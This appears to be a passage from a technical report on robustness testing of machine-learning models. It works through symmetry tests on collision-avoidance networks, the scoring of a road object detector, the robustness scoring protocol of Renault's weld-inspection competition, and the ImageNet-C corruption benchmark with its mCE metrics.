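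However, some of the mismatches may come from the relation itself. A mirror image reverses two inputs, the direction of the other aircraft and its heading. Girard-Satabin and colleagues conclude that the networks have a low but noticeable sensitivity to "symmetry on one input". If AIMOS reversed only the direction, it would have turned an aircraft crossing from the left into one on the right that is flying away. A network that changed its advice from "weak right" to "clear of conflict" could then be correct in both cases.

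The previous advice needs mirroring too. If the drone has just turned left, then in the mirrored situation it has just turned right, and a different network handles that. An engineer should therefore compare the two networks. Neither publication reports whether AIMOS did so. This objection doesn't apply to the first row, because "clear of conflict" is its own mirror image.

The relation also rules out every useful answer when another aircraft approaches exactly head-on at the same speed as the drone. Mirroring leaves this encounter unchanged, so only "clear of conflict" satisfies the relation, although the drone has to turn left or right.

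Even with a perfect relation, the test could not show that a network avoids collisions. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" would be 100% stable, as would one that always advises turning towards the other aircraft. To rule out these symmetrical mistakes, an engineer needs other evidence, such as a comparison with known correct advice or a simulation that counts collisions. The symmetry test still takes little effort, and it found three networks that need attention.

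CEA-List also used AIMOS to rank models for Renault's weld inspection by their stability on increasingly blurry photographs. It concludes from the two cases that the software is easy to use and applicable to very different problems. The cases give some support for the claim of broad applicability, since one involves photographs and the other a few numbers, but the claim that AIMOS is easy to use is the developer's opinion of its own tool.

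### A road detector and the scoring of boxes

Metamorphic testing becomes harder to score when a model has to find objects as well as name them. In *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System*, Wozniak, Segura Rueda and colleagues (2022) tested such a model, from the French company Lacroix, as a black box. The model uses cameras at road junctions to detect people, cars, bicycles, motorcycles, trucks and buses, and the traffic-light control system uses the results. Lacroix expected cities to have different cameras, so it wanted to know whether the detector would still work after a change of equipment.

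They derived the perturbations from the camera equipment. Wozniak's French slide presentation about the work, *Retour d'expérience*, lists eight properties of the camera and eleven settings of the image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw data into a picture. A slow shutter causes blur, high gain causes noise, and a wrong white balance changes the colours. A poor lens can leave coloured fringes around objects (chromatic aberration). Wozniak considers knowledge of the equipment essential because published collections of perturbations are often too generic, with changes that are unrealistic or incomplete for a particular use.

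Wozniak and colleagues compared the detector with reference models and found that both its robustness and the metrics used to measure it could be improved. According to the slides, the reference models were Faster R-CNN, an established detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos, and a version of Lacroix's detector retrained on data that included perturbed pictures. The comparison with Faster R-CNN is hard to interpret because the two detectors differ in both design and training data. BDD100K was filmed from moving cars, whereas Lacroix's cameras stand at junctions. The retrained version is a better comparison for deciding whether to add perturbed pictures to the training data, but it should also be tested on perturbations that were not in its own training data.

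Unlike a classifier's label, a detector's box almost never matches the correct one exactly, so testers use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Testers often count a detection as correct only if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5.

If a predicted box is the same size as a correct box 100 pixels wide but is shifted sideways by d pixels, the IoU is (100 − d) ÷ (100 + d). A shift of 33 pixels gives 0.504, which counts as correct, but a shift of 34 gives 0.493, which the tester records as two errors, a false detection and a missed car. A noisy picture could cause many such errors even if the detector still found every car. With a lower threshold, however, the tester would accept boxes in the wrong lane.

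Some perturbations move the objects in an image. If the tester simulates a lens that bends the edges of the picture, a car near the edge changes position, and the tester has to move the box that marks its correct location too. Otherwise the tester would penalise the detector for finding the car where it now appears.

Even with well-placed boxes, the usual overall score, mean average precision (mAP), can hide dangerous errors. Average precision combines how many of the detector's boxes are correct for one class of object with how many of the real objects in that class it finds, and mAP is the average over all classes. If noise reduces average precision for people from 0.80 to 0.50 and leaves the other five classes at 0.80, the mAP falls only to 0.75. Wozniak considers mAP insufficient because it does not show, for example, the number of missed objects. A follow-up on the same detector, *Robustness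 Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems* (2024), sets the goal of keeping that number as close to zero as possible, because a missed pedestrian could be killed.

The test set also limits what the result shows. According to the follow-up, Lacroix trained the detector on 30,000 day and night pictures from France and Vietnam, but the test set contains 2,645 daytime pictures from France. A good result on these would not show that the detector tolerates camera noise at night, when it is usually worse.

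The follow-up also proposes a common scale for different perturbations, based on how much they change the picture. It measures the distance between two pictures as 1 − SSIM, where SSIM is the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. For chromatic aberration, a setting of 0.25 gives a distance of 0.223 and the maximum setting of 1 gives 0.303, so the first quarter of the setting's range produces nearly three quarters of the change. On a robustness curve plotted against the setting, performance might seem to collapse early and then level off simply because the pictures change much less at higher settings.

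The authors then let the tolerance depend on the distance d:

|performance on original pictures − performance on perturbed pictures| ≤ ε(d)

A second detector, which looks for lesions in CT scans, illustrates this. A medical expert estimated that the scans become much harder for a person to read at a distance of about 0.25. The tolerance is 0.01 up to that distance and d beyond it. The perturbed scans had an average distance of 0.154, and average precision fell from 0.340 to 0.246. This drop of 0.094 is more than nine times the tolerance of 0.01, so the detector clearly failed.

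Above 0.25, however, the rule becomes very lenient. The tolerance jumps from 0.01 at a distance of 0.25 to 0.26 at a distance of 0.26. At a distance of 0.34, it equals the detector's average precision on the original scans, so a detector that found no lesions would pass on that metric. A fixed minimum performance, like the minimum accuracy suggested for the toll station, would prevent this.

Wozniak says it is unclear which robustness thresholds are acceptable or how to define them. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that there is still no standardised way to measure how bad the weather must get before a self-driving car's object detector becomes unsafe.

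## A complete scoring protocol for Renault's weld inspection

Engineers decided how to measure robustness for Renault's weld inspection and how much it should count toward the final score. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, the scoring rules for a public competition held in 2025, gives their formulas and weights. An outsider can therefore trace how the factory's needs lead to a final score, and check whether the test covers the conditions the factory specified.

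### The task and the data

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes how Renault inspects the welds on rear axles. Robots weld the parts, several cameras photograph each weld, and an operator looks at the photographs on a screen and judges the weld compliant, non-compliant or unknown. The robots rarely make a bad weld, so the operator's attention is likely to slip. Renault wanted a model to make a first judgement.

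The model labels each weld OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN. The operator checks every weld labelled KO or UNKNOWN, so the model saves work only when it labels a weld OK, and only a wrong OK lets a defect through. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* requires that the model never classify a defective weld as OK.

According to the competition's home page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the data consist of 22,851 photographs of three weld seams, and only 500 of them (2.2%) show a defect. A program that always answered OK would be right 97.8% of the time and miss every defect, so accuracy is of little use. The organisers kept a representative 20% of the data for evaluation, which would include only about 100 defective welds, so a few photographs can noticeably change a score. The foundation's later dataset has about 114,000 photographs of 12 types of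 seam, and an even smaller share of them, 1.4%, show a defect.

IRT SystemX ran the competition with Renault's support from 17 March to 17 August 2025. The first prize was €4,000. The organisers tested each entry as a black box, as they explain in *How to build your AI component*. An entry received a photograph, the name of the seam and the resolution. It returned a label, and could also return a probability for each of the three answers and an "out-of-domain score", meant to reach 1 when the photograph was unsuitable for a reliable judgement.

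### Seven design stages

The organisers designed the evaluation in seven stages. Applied to blur, they work as follows:

1. **Evaluation specification.** The engineers decide which behaviour to check. Here, the model's output should stay the same when the photograph becomes blurrier.
2. **Evaluation set specification.** They decide what data could reveal this behaviour, such as photographs of the same welds at increasing levels of blur.
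3. **Evaluation set design.** They select or generate those data. For the robustness test, they blur part of the ordinary test set in software.
4. **Evaluation set validation.** They check that the data are reliable and represent the intended conditions.
5. **Criteria specification.** They decide what would count as the presence or absence of the behaviour, for example that the model still classifies welds well as the blur increases.
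6. **Metrics design.** They choose a number to measure this, here the area under the robustness curve.
7. **Trust-KPI design.** They combine the numbers for one attribute, such as robustness, into a single key performance indicator (KPI).

The fourth stage is to check whether the perturbed data resemble what the machine will encounter, a step that Awadid and Robert's process lacks. The organisers do not explain how they did this for the robustness test, except that they set two limits by eye.

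The behaviour chosen in the first stage is stability, but the metric in the sixth stage measures performance. Performance is the better choice when defects are rare, because a program that always answers OK is perfectly stable but misses every defect.

### From precision to the F1 score

At first, the organisers measured performance at each level of perturbation by precision, the share of the model's KO answers that are correct. They call a defective weld with the answer OK a "false negative", so KO is evidently the positive class. Let TP be the number of defective welds that the model labels KO, FP the number of good welds that it labels KO, and FN the number of defective welds that it fails to label KO. Then:

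precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose the test includes 100 defective welds. On clean photographs, the model finds 90 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. On strongly blurred photographs, it finds only 20 but raises no false alarms, so its precision rises to 100%. The F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.33 because it also reflects the 80 missed defects.

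On 13 June 2025, after feedback from the competition's warm-up phase, the organisers replaced precision with the F1 score (the F-beta score at β = 1). IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the scoring formula only until the development phase began on 14 April, although another clause gave the organisers a general right to modify the rules. Competitors who had tuned their models for precision had about two months left to adapt.

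The F1 score also depends on the proportion of defects in the test set. A model that finds 90% of defects and raises a false alarm on 1% of good welds has an F1 score of 0.94 on a set with equal numbers of good and defective welds. The competition's data has about 45 good welds for every defective one, and at that ratio the same model scores only 0.77 because there are many more good welds to raise false alarms on. The organisers describe the photographs in the robustness test as a "weld-balanced" subset. This could mean equal numbers of good and defective welds or equal numbers from each seam, and the score would resemble the model's score in the factory only in the second case.

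The F1 score may also treat an UNKNOWN answer for a defective weld the same as a wrong OK. The organisers do not explain how the score handles UNKNOWN, but under the usual definition both answers count as missed defects. Two models that each label 50 of 100 blurred defective welds KO and raise no false alarms would then both have an F1 score of 0.67. If one model answers UNKNOWN for the other 50, the operator still sees every defect, whereas if the second answers OK for them, 50 defective welds pass the inspection.

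### The area under the robustness curve

For each type of perturbation, the organisers measure performance at increasing severities and calculate the area under the resulting curve. They rescale every metric to between 0 and 1, so the area must be divided by the width of the tested range. A model with an F1 score of 1 at every severity then has an area of 1.

Here are two invented models, tested at five equally spaced levels of blur:

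| Blur level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score of Model E | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F1 score of Model F | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If straight lines connect the points, the two end points count half and the others count fully. For Model E, this gives:

area = (0.95 ÷ 2 + 0.93 + 0.88 + 0.70 + 0.40 ÷ 2) ÷ 4 = 3.185 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80

Model F also has an area of 0.80, but Model E scores much higher up to level 2, so it would suit a production line with a firmly mounted camera. At level 4, Model E scores half as much as Model F, so Model F would be safer if the camera might work loose.

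A requirement on the F1 score would also distinguish the two models. If the score may fall by at most 0.10, Model F passes at every level and Model E passes only up to level 2. If the score must be at least 0.85, Model E passes up to level 2 and Model F fails at every level, even on clean photographs. The area cannot replace either requirement because it combines a model's nominal performance with its drop in performance.

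The area also gives every part of the severity range the same weight. If nearly all photographs in the factory are at levels 0 and 1, the area understates how useful Model E would be. An engineer who knows how often each level occurs could weight the levels accordingly. Other averages over severity, such as the mean corruption error that researchers report for ImageNet-C (a public collection of corrupted photographs), also hide the shape of the curve.

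### The tested range and the operational domain

The organisers say that their perturbations stay within the ODD. The ODD on the competition's home page gives a different picture:

| Condition | ODD | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Luminosity | 60 to 140 lumens | Darker and brighter until the weld is no longer visible |
| Blur | "Variable" | Increasing until the weld is no longer visible |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | −30° to 30° |
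| Translation | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels |

Two thirds of the tested range of rotation lies outside the ODD. Testing beyond the ODD can show how much margin a model has, but here those results count towards the same area as results from inside it. The ODD requires the model to return UNKNOWN for any photograph outside its limits. Suppose a model has an F1 score of 0.95 up to 10° and returns UNKNOWN beyond that. If UNKNOWN counts as a miss, its F1 score is zero over two thirds of the range and its area is about 0.32. A model with an F1 score of 0.60 at every angle would have an area of 0.60, although it is far worse at the angles that occur in the factory.

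Competitors may not have followed the rule so strictly. In a separate test of whether models recognise unsuitable photographs, the organisers ask "Is the weld sufficiently visible?", and a weld at 20° usually is. So the competition defined its domain in two ways, by angle and by visibility, and these definitions require different answers for the same photograph.

The translation test covers too little of the permitted range. At the ODD's scale of 100 pixels to 5 mm, 20 pixels correspond to 1 mm, a fifth of the permitted shift. The organisers use the same 20 pixels for photographs of 1920 by 1080 pixels and those of 960 by 540. If the scale applies to the larger format, 20 pixels in the smaller one correspond to 2 mm. The organisers also move the picture equally far along both axes, always in the same diagonal direction. A model that fails when the part is 3 mm out of place, or when it moves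 the opposite way, could still get full marks.

The limits for luminosity and blur are hard to compare with the ODD. The lumen measures the light that a lamp emits, and an engineer cannot read it off an image file. The ODD gives no number for blur. The dataset includes a measured blur level for each photograph and classes those above 950 as "clean", but the organisers explain in the competition's *FAQ* that these values are unrelated to the ODD.

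Instead, the organisers stopped increasing the perturbation when they could no longer see the weld. This is useful because a model that fails where a person can still judge the weld has a real weakness. But another engineer might stop at a different level, which can change the result. If the organisers had stopped at level 3 in the example, Model E's area would have been 0.88 instead of 0.80, and it would have clearly beaten Model F.

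The organisers also describe the limit for blur in two ways. In the protocol, it is the point where the weld is no longer visible, but in the *FAQ* it is the point where a person can no longer see the weld's condition. A small defect can disappear in the blur while the seam is still easy to see, so between those two points the model would lose marks for missing a defect that the photograph no longer shows.

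Kaakai and Raffi used measurements to set limits for the same kind of inspection. They ran Renault's model on photographs with altered brightness and blur and found the range in which it worked well. Outside that range, its F1 score dropped sharply. Another engineer could repeat this procedure, but the limits depend on the model, so a weak model would get a narrow domain in which it appears robust. Such limits suit a program that warns when one model is about to become unreliable, which is what Kaakai and Raffi were building. A competition between different models needs the same limits for all of them.

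LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated the warning program on 11,000 photographs. The program raised an alarm for 90% to 100% of those with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type of disturbance, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. In the factory, each false alarm would send a usable photograph to the operator.

### Weights and rescaling

The organisers combine the four areas, each written as r, into one robustness score:

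robustness = 0.3 × r(blur) + 0.3 × r(luminosity) + 0.2 × r(rotation) + 0.2 × r(translation)

A good result for one perturbation can therefore make up for a bad result for another. A model with an area of 0.40 for blur and 0.95 for each of the others gets 0.785, almost the same as a model with 0.80 for all four. If vibration on the production line blurs the images, the first model could be useless. A minimum area for each perturbation would prevent this, but the organisers set none.

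The total score is a weighted average of six attributes:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance on ordinary photographs | 0.30 |
| Robustness | 0.25 |
| Recognising unsuitable photographs | 0.20 |
| Quality of the stated probabilities | 0.15 |
| Performance on new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Handling of gradually worsening photographs | 0.05 |

Blur has a weight of 0.3 within robustness and 0.075 in the total, so a model that failed completely under blur would lose only 7.5 of 100 points, before the rescaling described below. The European Trustworthy AI Association says that in its competitions the industrial sponsor chooses the attributes and metrics, so these presumably reflect Renault's priorities. The home page also lists explainability, such as showing the operator where a defect is, but it has no weight in the total.

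Two other attributes also involve degraded photographs. To test whether a model detects unsuitable photographs, the organisers measure how reliably it gives them higher out-of-domain scores than suitable ones. Real photographs count for 70% of this result and artificially degraded ones for 30%. The organisers chose photographs that a person can easily judge because the weld is either easily visible or almost invisible. The test therefore leaves out borderline photographs, for which deciding whether to answer is hardest for the model.

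Before adding up the attributes, the organisers rescale each one. They choose two thresholds for the raw score, α₁ and α₂, assign them new values, β₁ and β₂, and connect the points with straight lines. For a raw score x between the thresholds, the new score is:

β₁ + (β₂ − β₁) × (x − α₁) ÷ (α₂ − α₁)

With invented values of α₁ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.9, a raw robustness score of 0.80 becomes 0.70, and 0.88 becomes 0.86. Between raw scores of 0.5 and 0.9, rescaling doubles every difference. Below 0.5, it shrinks differences, so a fall in the raw score from 0.5 to 0 lowers the rescaled score by just 0.1. The protocol does not include the actual thresholds, so an outsider who knows a model's four areas cannot work out how many points they contribute.

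In June, the organisers adjusted the scaling and weights using fictional solutions whose answers they wrote by hand. They wanted a solution with about 3% errors to score around 90 on most attributes, and one that always answers UNKNOWN to score around 10. This confirms that the formula ranks very good solutions above very bad ones, but it doesn't help choose between two plausible models such as E and F.

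### The cost of a missed defect

The organisers also published what each answer costs, without naming a unit:

| | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Weld is good | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

They multiply these costs by 0.2 for one seam and by 0.4 for each of the other two. A missed defect costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, but the F1 score weights the two errors equally. Suppose a test with blurred photographs covers 2,000 welds, of which 100 are defective. Model G misses 20 defects and raises no false alarms. Model H finds every defect but raises 25 false alarms. Both have an F1 score of 0.89. Without the seam factors, Model G's answers cost 62,872 and Model H's cost 4,140.

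The costs also determine when a model should answer UNKNOWN. If p is the probability that a weld is defective, the expected cost of each answer is:

OK: 3,000p + 0.4(1 − p)

UNKNOWN: 41p + 20(1 − p)

KO: 26.4p + 30(1 − p)

OK is the cheapest answer only if p is below about 0.7%, and KO only if p is above about 41%. In between, the model should answer UNKNOWN. If a photograph is too blurred to show anything about the weld, the best estimate of p is the overall share of defects, 2.2%, so UNKNOWN is the cheapest answer. A model that answers UNKNOWN more often as the blur increases is therefore doing what the factory needs, but its robustness score may fall.

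The costs do affect other attributes, including performance on ordinary photographs. For perturbed photographs, they matter only in the test in which the photographs gradually worsen, where they determine half of an attribute with a weight of 0.05. An outsider cannot reproduce the calculation even for ordinary photographs. The published formula turns the total cost C into a score of e^(−C). A thousand correct OK answers on a seam with a factor of 0.4 have a total cost of 160, so even a perfect model would score e^(−160), which is practically zero. The organisers must scale the costs in a way they do not describe.

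An engineer could close the gap in the robustness test without running the model again, by using the recorded answers to calculate the average cost per weld at each level of blur. A plot of this cost against the level of blur would show where the model starts to let defects through, and would distinguish an UNKNOWN from a wrong OK.

### The earlier ranking and the competition's results

Before the competition, CEA-List used AIMOS to rank Renault's weld models. The testers varied exposure as well as blur and kept both within limits they had set beforehand. In its text, CEA-List gives no figures and does not name the models, but reports that Renault planned to integrate AIMOS into its quality control.

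That ranking and the competition's robustness score could favour different models. With so few defects, even a serious model can have a stability of 98% and still change its answer on most of the defective welds. An engineer who ranks weld models by stability should therefore calculate stability separately for good and defective welds.

The European Trustworthy AI Association reported in a short account in November 2025 that the total score in the competition rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. This account appears to be the only published outcome. Neither the organisers nor the competitors seem to have published robustness scores for individual entries. The robustness figures in the protocol are all for the fictional solutions.

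We can infer little about an entry's robustness from a total of 85, because its robustness score after rescaling could have been anywhere between 40 and 100. An entry with 100 points for everything else would need only 40 for robustness, since 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85.

The rise from 30 to 85 is also hard to interpret. The organisers changed the scoring formula in June, and the association does not say whether the 30 dates from before the change. If it does, part of the rise may come from the new formula. Competitors could also submit up to five entries a day and see the total score each time, or up to 630 attempts over the 18-week development phase. Some of the improvement may therefore come from competitors adapting their entries to the test data, and IRT SystemX does not promise in its rules to use fresh data for the final ranking.

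Prize winners had to agree to open-source their code. With that code, an engineer could rerun the winning models on perturbed photographs and plot the missing robustness curves. The foundation's larger dataset would help, because it has fields for the original of each artificial photograph and for the intended blur, luminosity, rotation and translation. The engineer could also match each perturbed photograph with its original to calculate stability and count the defective welds whose predicted label changed from KO to OK.

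## ImageNet-C and fixed sets of image corruptions

The organisers of the weld competition chose their own perturbations, so an engineer can't compare the competition's robustness scores with those from another test. Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem, because each team tested on its own few kinds of noise or blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) therefore introduced ImageNet-C, a fixed set of corrupted photographs, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. A fixed set also makes it harder for researchers to report only the corruptions their model handles well.

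### The photographs and the training rule

ImageNet is a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and kinds of tool. ImageNet-C contains corrupted copies of its 50,000 validation photographs, which developers normally keep out of training. There are 15 types of corruption:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (Poisson), impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
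| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images. The levels range from hardly noticeable to destructive, but the same level can be more damaging for one type than for another. AlexNet, an early neural network for images, misclassified 56.5% of the photographs with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise, averaged over the five levels.

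Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie applied the corruptions in memory instead, and they warn that this can change the results, especially for fine-grained noise. A test report should therefore state whether the engineer downloaded the pictures or generated them.

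Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so if they do. The benchmark is meant to measure how a model copes with unfamiliar corruptions, which it cannot do if the model has trained on them. Developers may train on ImageNet and any other data, including images with other distortions such as uniform noise. The benchmark provides four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

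A toll company that knows its cameras shake should probably train its model on blurred photographs. The model's ImageNet-C score for blur would then be little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar corruptions, but the company needs a model that can handle the blur it expects.

### Mean corruption error

To turn 75 error rates into one score, Hendrycks and Dietterich first add up a model's errors over the five severities of each corruption and divide by AlexNet's total. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of photographs that model f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) is:

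CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] ÷ [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7, which is relative to AlexNet and is not its error rate. Multiplying its CE values by AlexNet's errors gives an average error of about 61% on the corrupted images, compared with 23.9% on clean photographs.

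A low mCE can simply reflect high accuracy on clean photographs. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean))] ÷ [sum over s of (E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean))]

For each corruption, the relative corruption error is the model's average drop in accuracy divided by AlexNet's. The relative mCE is the average of these ratios over all corruptions.

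Here is an example with two corruptions. AlexNet's errors are the published ones, averaged over the severities, and the other two models are invented.

| | Clean error | Error with Gaussian noise | Error with altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| Model J | 30% | 70% | 38% |
| Model K | 20% | 66% | 32% |

mCE of J = (70 ÷ 88.6 + 38 ÷ 56.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 73.1%

mCE of K = (66 ÷ 88.6 + 32 ÷ 56.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 65.6%

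AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points with noise and by 13.0 with altered brightness, so:

relative mCE of J = (40 ÷ 45.1 + 8 ÷ 13.0) ÷ 2 ≈ 75.1%

relative mCE of K = (46 ÷ 45.1 + 12 ÷ 13.0) ÷ 2 ≈ 97.2%

Model K scores better on mCE, and Model J scores better on relative mCE. A toll company should prefer Model K, which makes fewer errors in every column. Relative mCE is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design degrades less, but it is misleading on its own, because a model that is wrong on every photograph, clean or corrupted, gets a perfect score of zero.

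Mean corruption error (mCE) and relative mCE can also rank real models differently. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). From such results, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate since AlexNet but hardly more robust.

They also write that any reference model could replace AlexNet. The formula does work with any reference, but the choice affects how much each corruption counts. In the example, one extra point of error under altered brightness raises the mCE 1.6 times as much as one extra point under noise, and raises the relative mCE 3.5 times as much. A different reference could therefore reverse a close ranking. Mintun and colleagues report the plain average error, which needs no reference model.

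Averaging over many corruptions helps catch side effects that a test with noise alone could miss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich added a program that removes noise from the photographs, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that it also removed fine details from pictures that had no noise.

A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, tests stability, which neither score measures. It turns each photograph into a sequence of slightly changed frames. When the size of the picture changed gradually, ResNet-18 changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time.

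### Corruptions that overlap

Seven of the 15 corruptions are types of noise or blur. If the same weakness makes a model fail on several of them, the mCE counts that weakness several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. For each pair of corruptions, they trained three copies of a network: one on clean pictures, one with the first corruption added to half of its pictures, and one with the second added to half. They then checked how much training on one corruption helped with the other.

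Let R₁ and R₂ be a network's accuracy under corruptions 1 and 2, each divided by its clean accuracy. Call the networks "clean", "m1" and "m2" after their training. The overlap is:

½ × [(R₂(m1) − R₂(clean)) ÷ (R₂(m2) − R₂(clean)) + (R₁(m2) − R₁(clean)) ÷ (R₁(m1) − R₁(clean))]

Suppose the clean-trained network keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these figures to 90% for noise and 60% for blur, while training on blur raises them to 55% for noise and 90% for blur. Under blur, training on noise therefore gains 10 points and training on blur gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. Under noise, training on blur gains 15 points and training on noise gains 50, a ratio of 0.30. The overlap is the average of the two ratios, 0.275. Two identical corruptions would score 1, and negative results count as zero.

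Laugros and colleagues calculated this for every pair in ImageNet-C, using 100 of the 1,000 classes. Two different network designs gave very similar results. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation overlapped most. The researchers then compared published versions of ResNet-50 on these eight corruptions and on the other seven, using CE values:

| Training method | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
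|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All three special methods use data augmentation, which means adding altered pictures to the training data. AugMix combines simple changes such as shifts and rotations, ANT adds noise that a second program is trained to make difficult for the model, and DeepAugment distorts pictures by disturbing the internals of another network. All three helped more with the overlapping group. ANT's gain was 21 points in that group and 5 in the other.

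The corruptions in the last two columns do not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" replaces the edge of the picture with a plain colour, and "obstruction" covers a square inside it. ANT and DeepAugment did worse than the standard network on these, although they did better on ImageNet-C. A toll company whose camera lenses collect mud would need to test for mud separately.

Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the imbalance of ImageNet-C, which developers had used to judge their methods. That may be partly right, but ANT trains on noise and would help most with noise whatever the benchmark contained. Weighting each kind of corruption equally isn't always best. If a camera shakes every day but is exposed to snow only once a year, blur should count for more than snow. Engineers can use the overlap score to choose the weights deliberately, and the Non-overlapping Corruption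 Benchmarker in the Confiance.ai collection applies the same idea.

### Training pictures that resemble the test

The training rule excludes the test corruptions but allows other changes that look much like them. In an example from Mintun and colleagues, laying several shifted copies of a picture over one another produces something that looks like motion blur. Networks trained on such pictures did better on motion blur although they had never trained on it, whereas training on colour changes didn't help.

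To measure resemblance, they run pictures through a network before and after a change and record how the values in its last hidden layer shift on average. Two changes are similar if they cause similar shifts. For each test corruption, they find the most similar change among 100,000 sampled training changes. They use the closest sample instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

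One study trained networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 using all 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training changes to the test corruption was above 0.6, so networks usually did better when their training included something similar to the test. Distance predicted error poorly for brightness.

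Next, they made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They called this set ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "C-bar", and chose the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The gains in the table are improvements over ordinary training, in percentage points:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
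|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps about 60%. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, with results ranging from 3.4 points better to 1.1 points worse, so the new set isn't simply harder.

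The exact figures depend on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. One of the two excluded corruptions resembles impulse noise, although the distance measure rated it as dissimilar.

Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on one group of corruptions and testing on another that looks different. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C don't suit this purpose because they resemble the main 15. For example, *BIRD* (2025) trained "teacher" models on the main corruptions, transferred the robustness to "student" models and tested the students on the extra four. Success in that test shows that robustness extends to related corruptions, but doesn't show whether it extends to very different ones. The problem is still current, since *Suppress and Diversify*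 (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant direction in research on corruption robustness.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict real failures?

The pictures in C-bar are also altered by a program. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether good results on such pictures carry over to unaltered photographs from a new source. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions.

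More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues subtract the accuracy that one would expect from a model's clean accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − β(clean accuracy)

The function β comes from a curve fitted to the accuracies of ordinary models. If models with a clean accuracy of 80% typically reach 68% on the new photographs, one that reaches 70% has an effective robustness of two percentage points.

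One of the collections of new photographs that Taori and colleagues used was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had gathered by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found that models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only weakly correlated with their effective robustness to the corruptions (r = 0.24), with one accounting for about 6% of the variation in the other. They concluded that robustness to synthetic changes often carries over little or not at all to natural ones.

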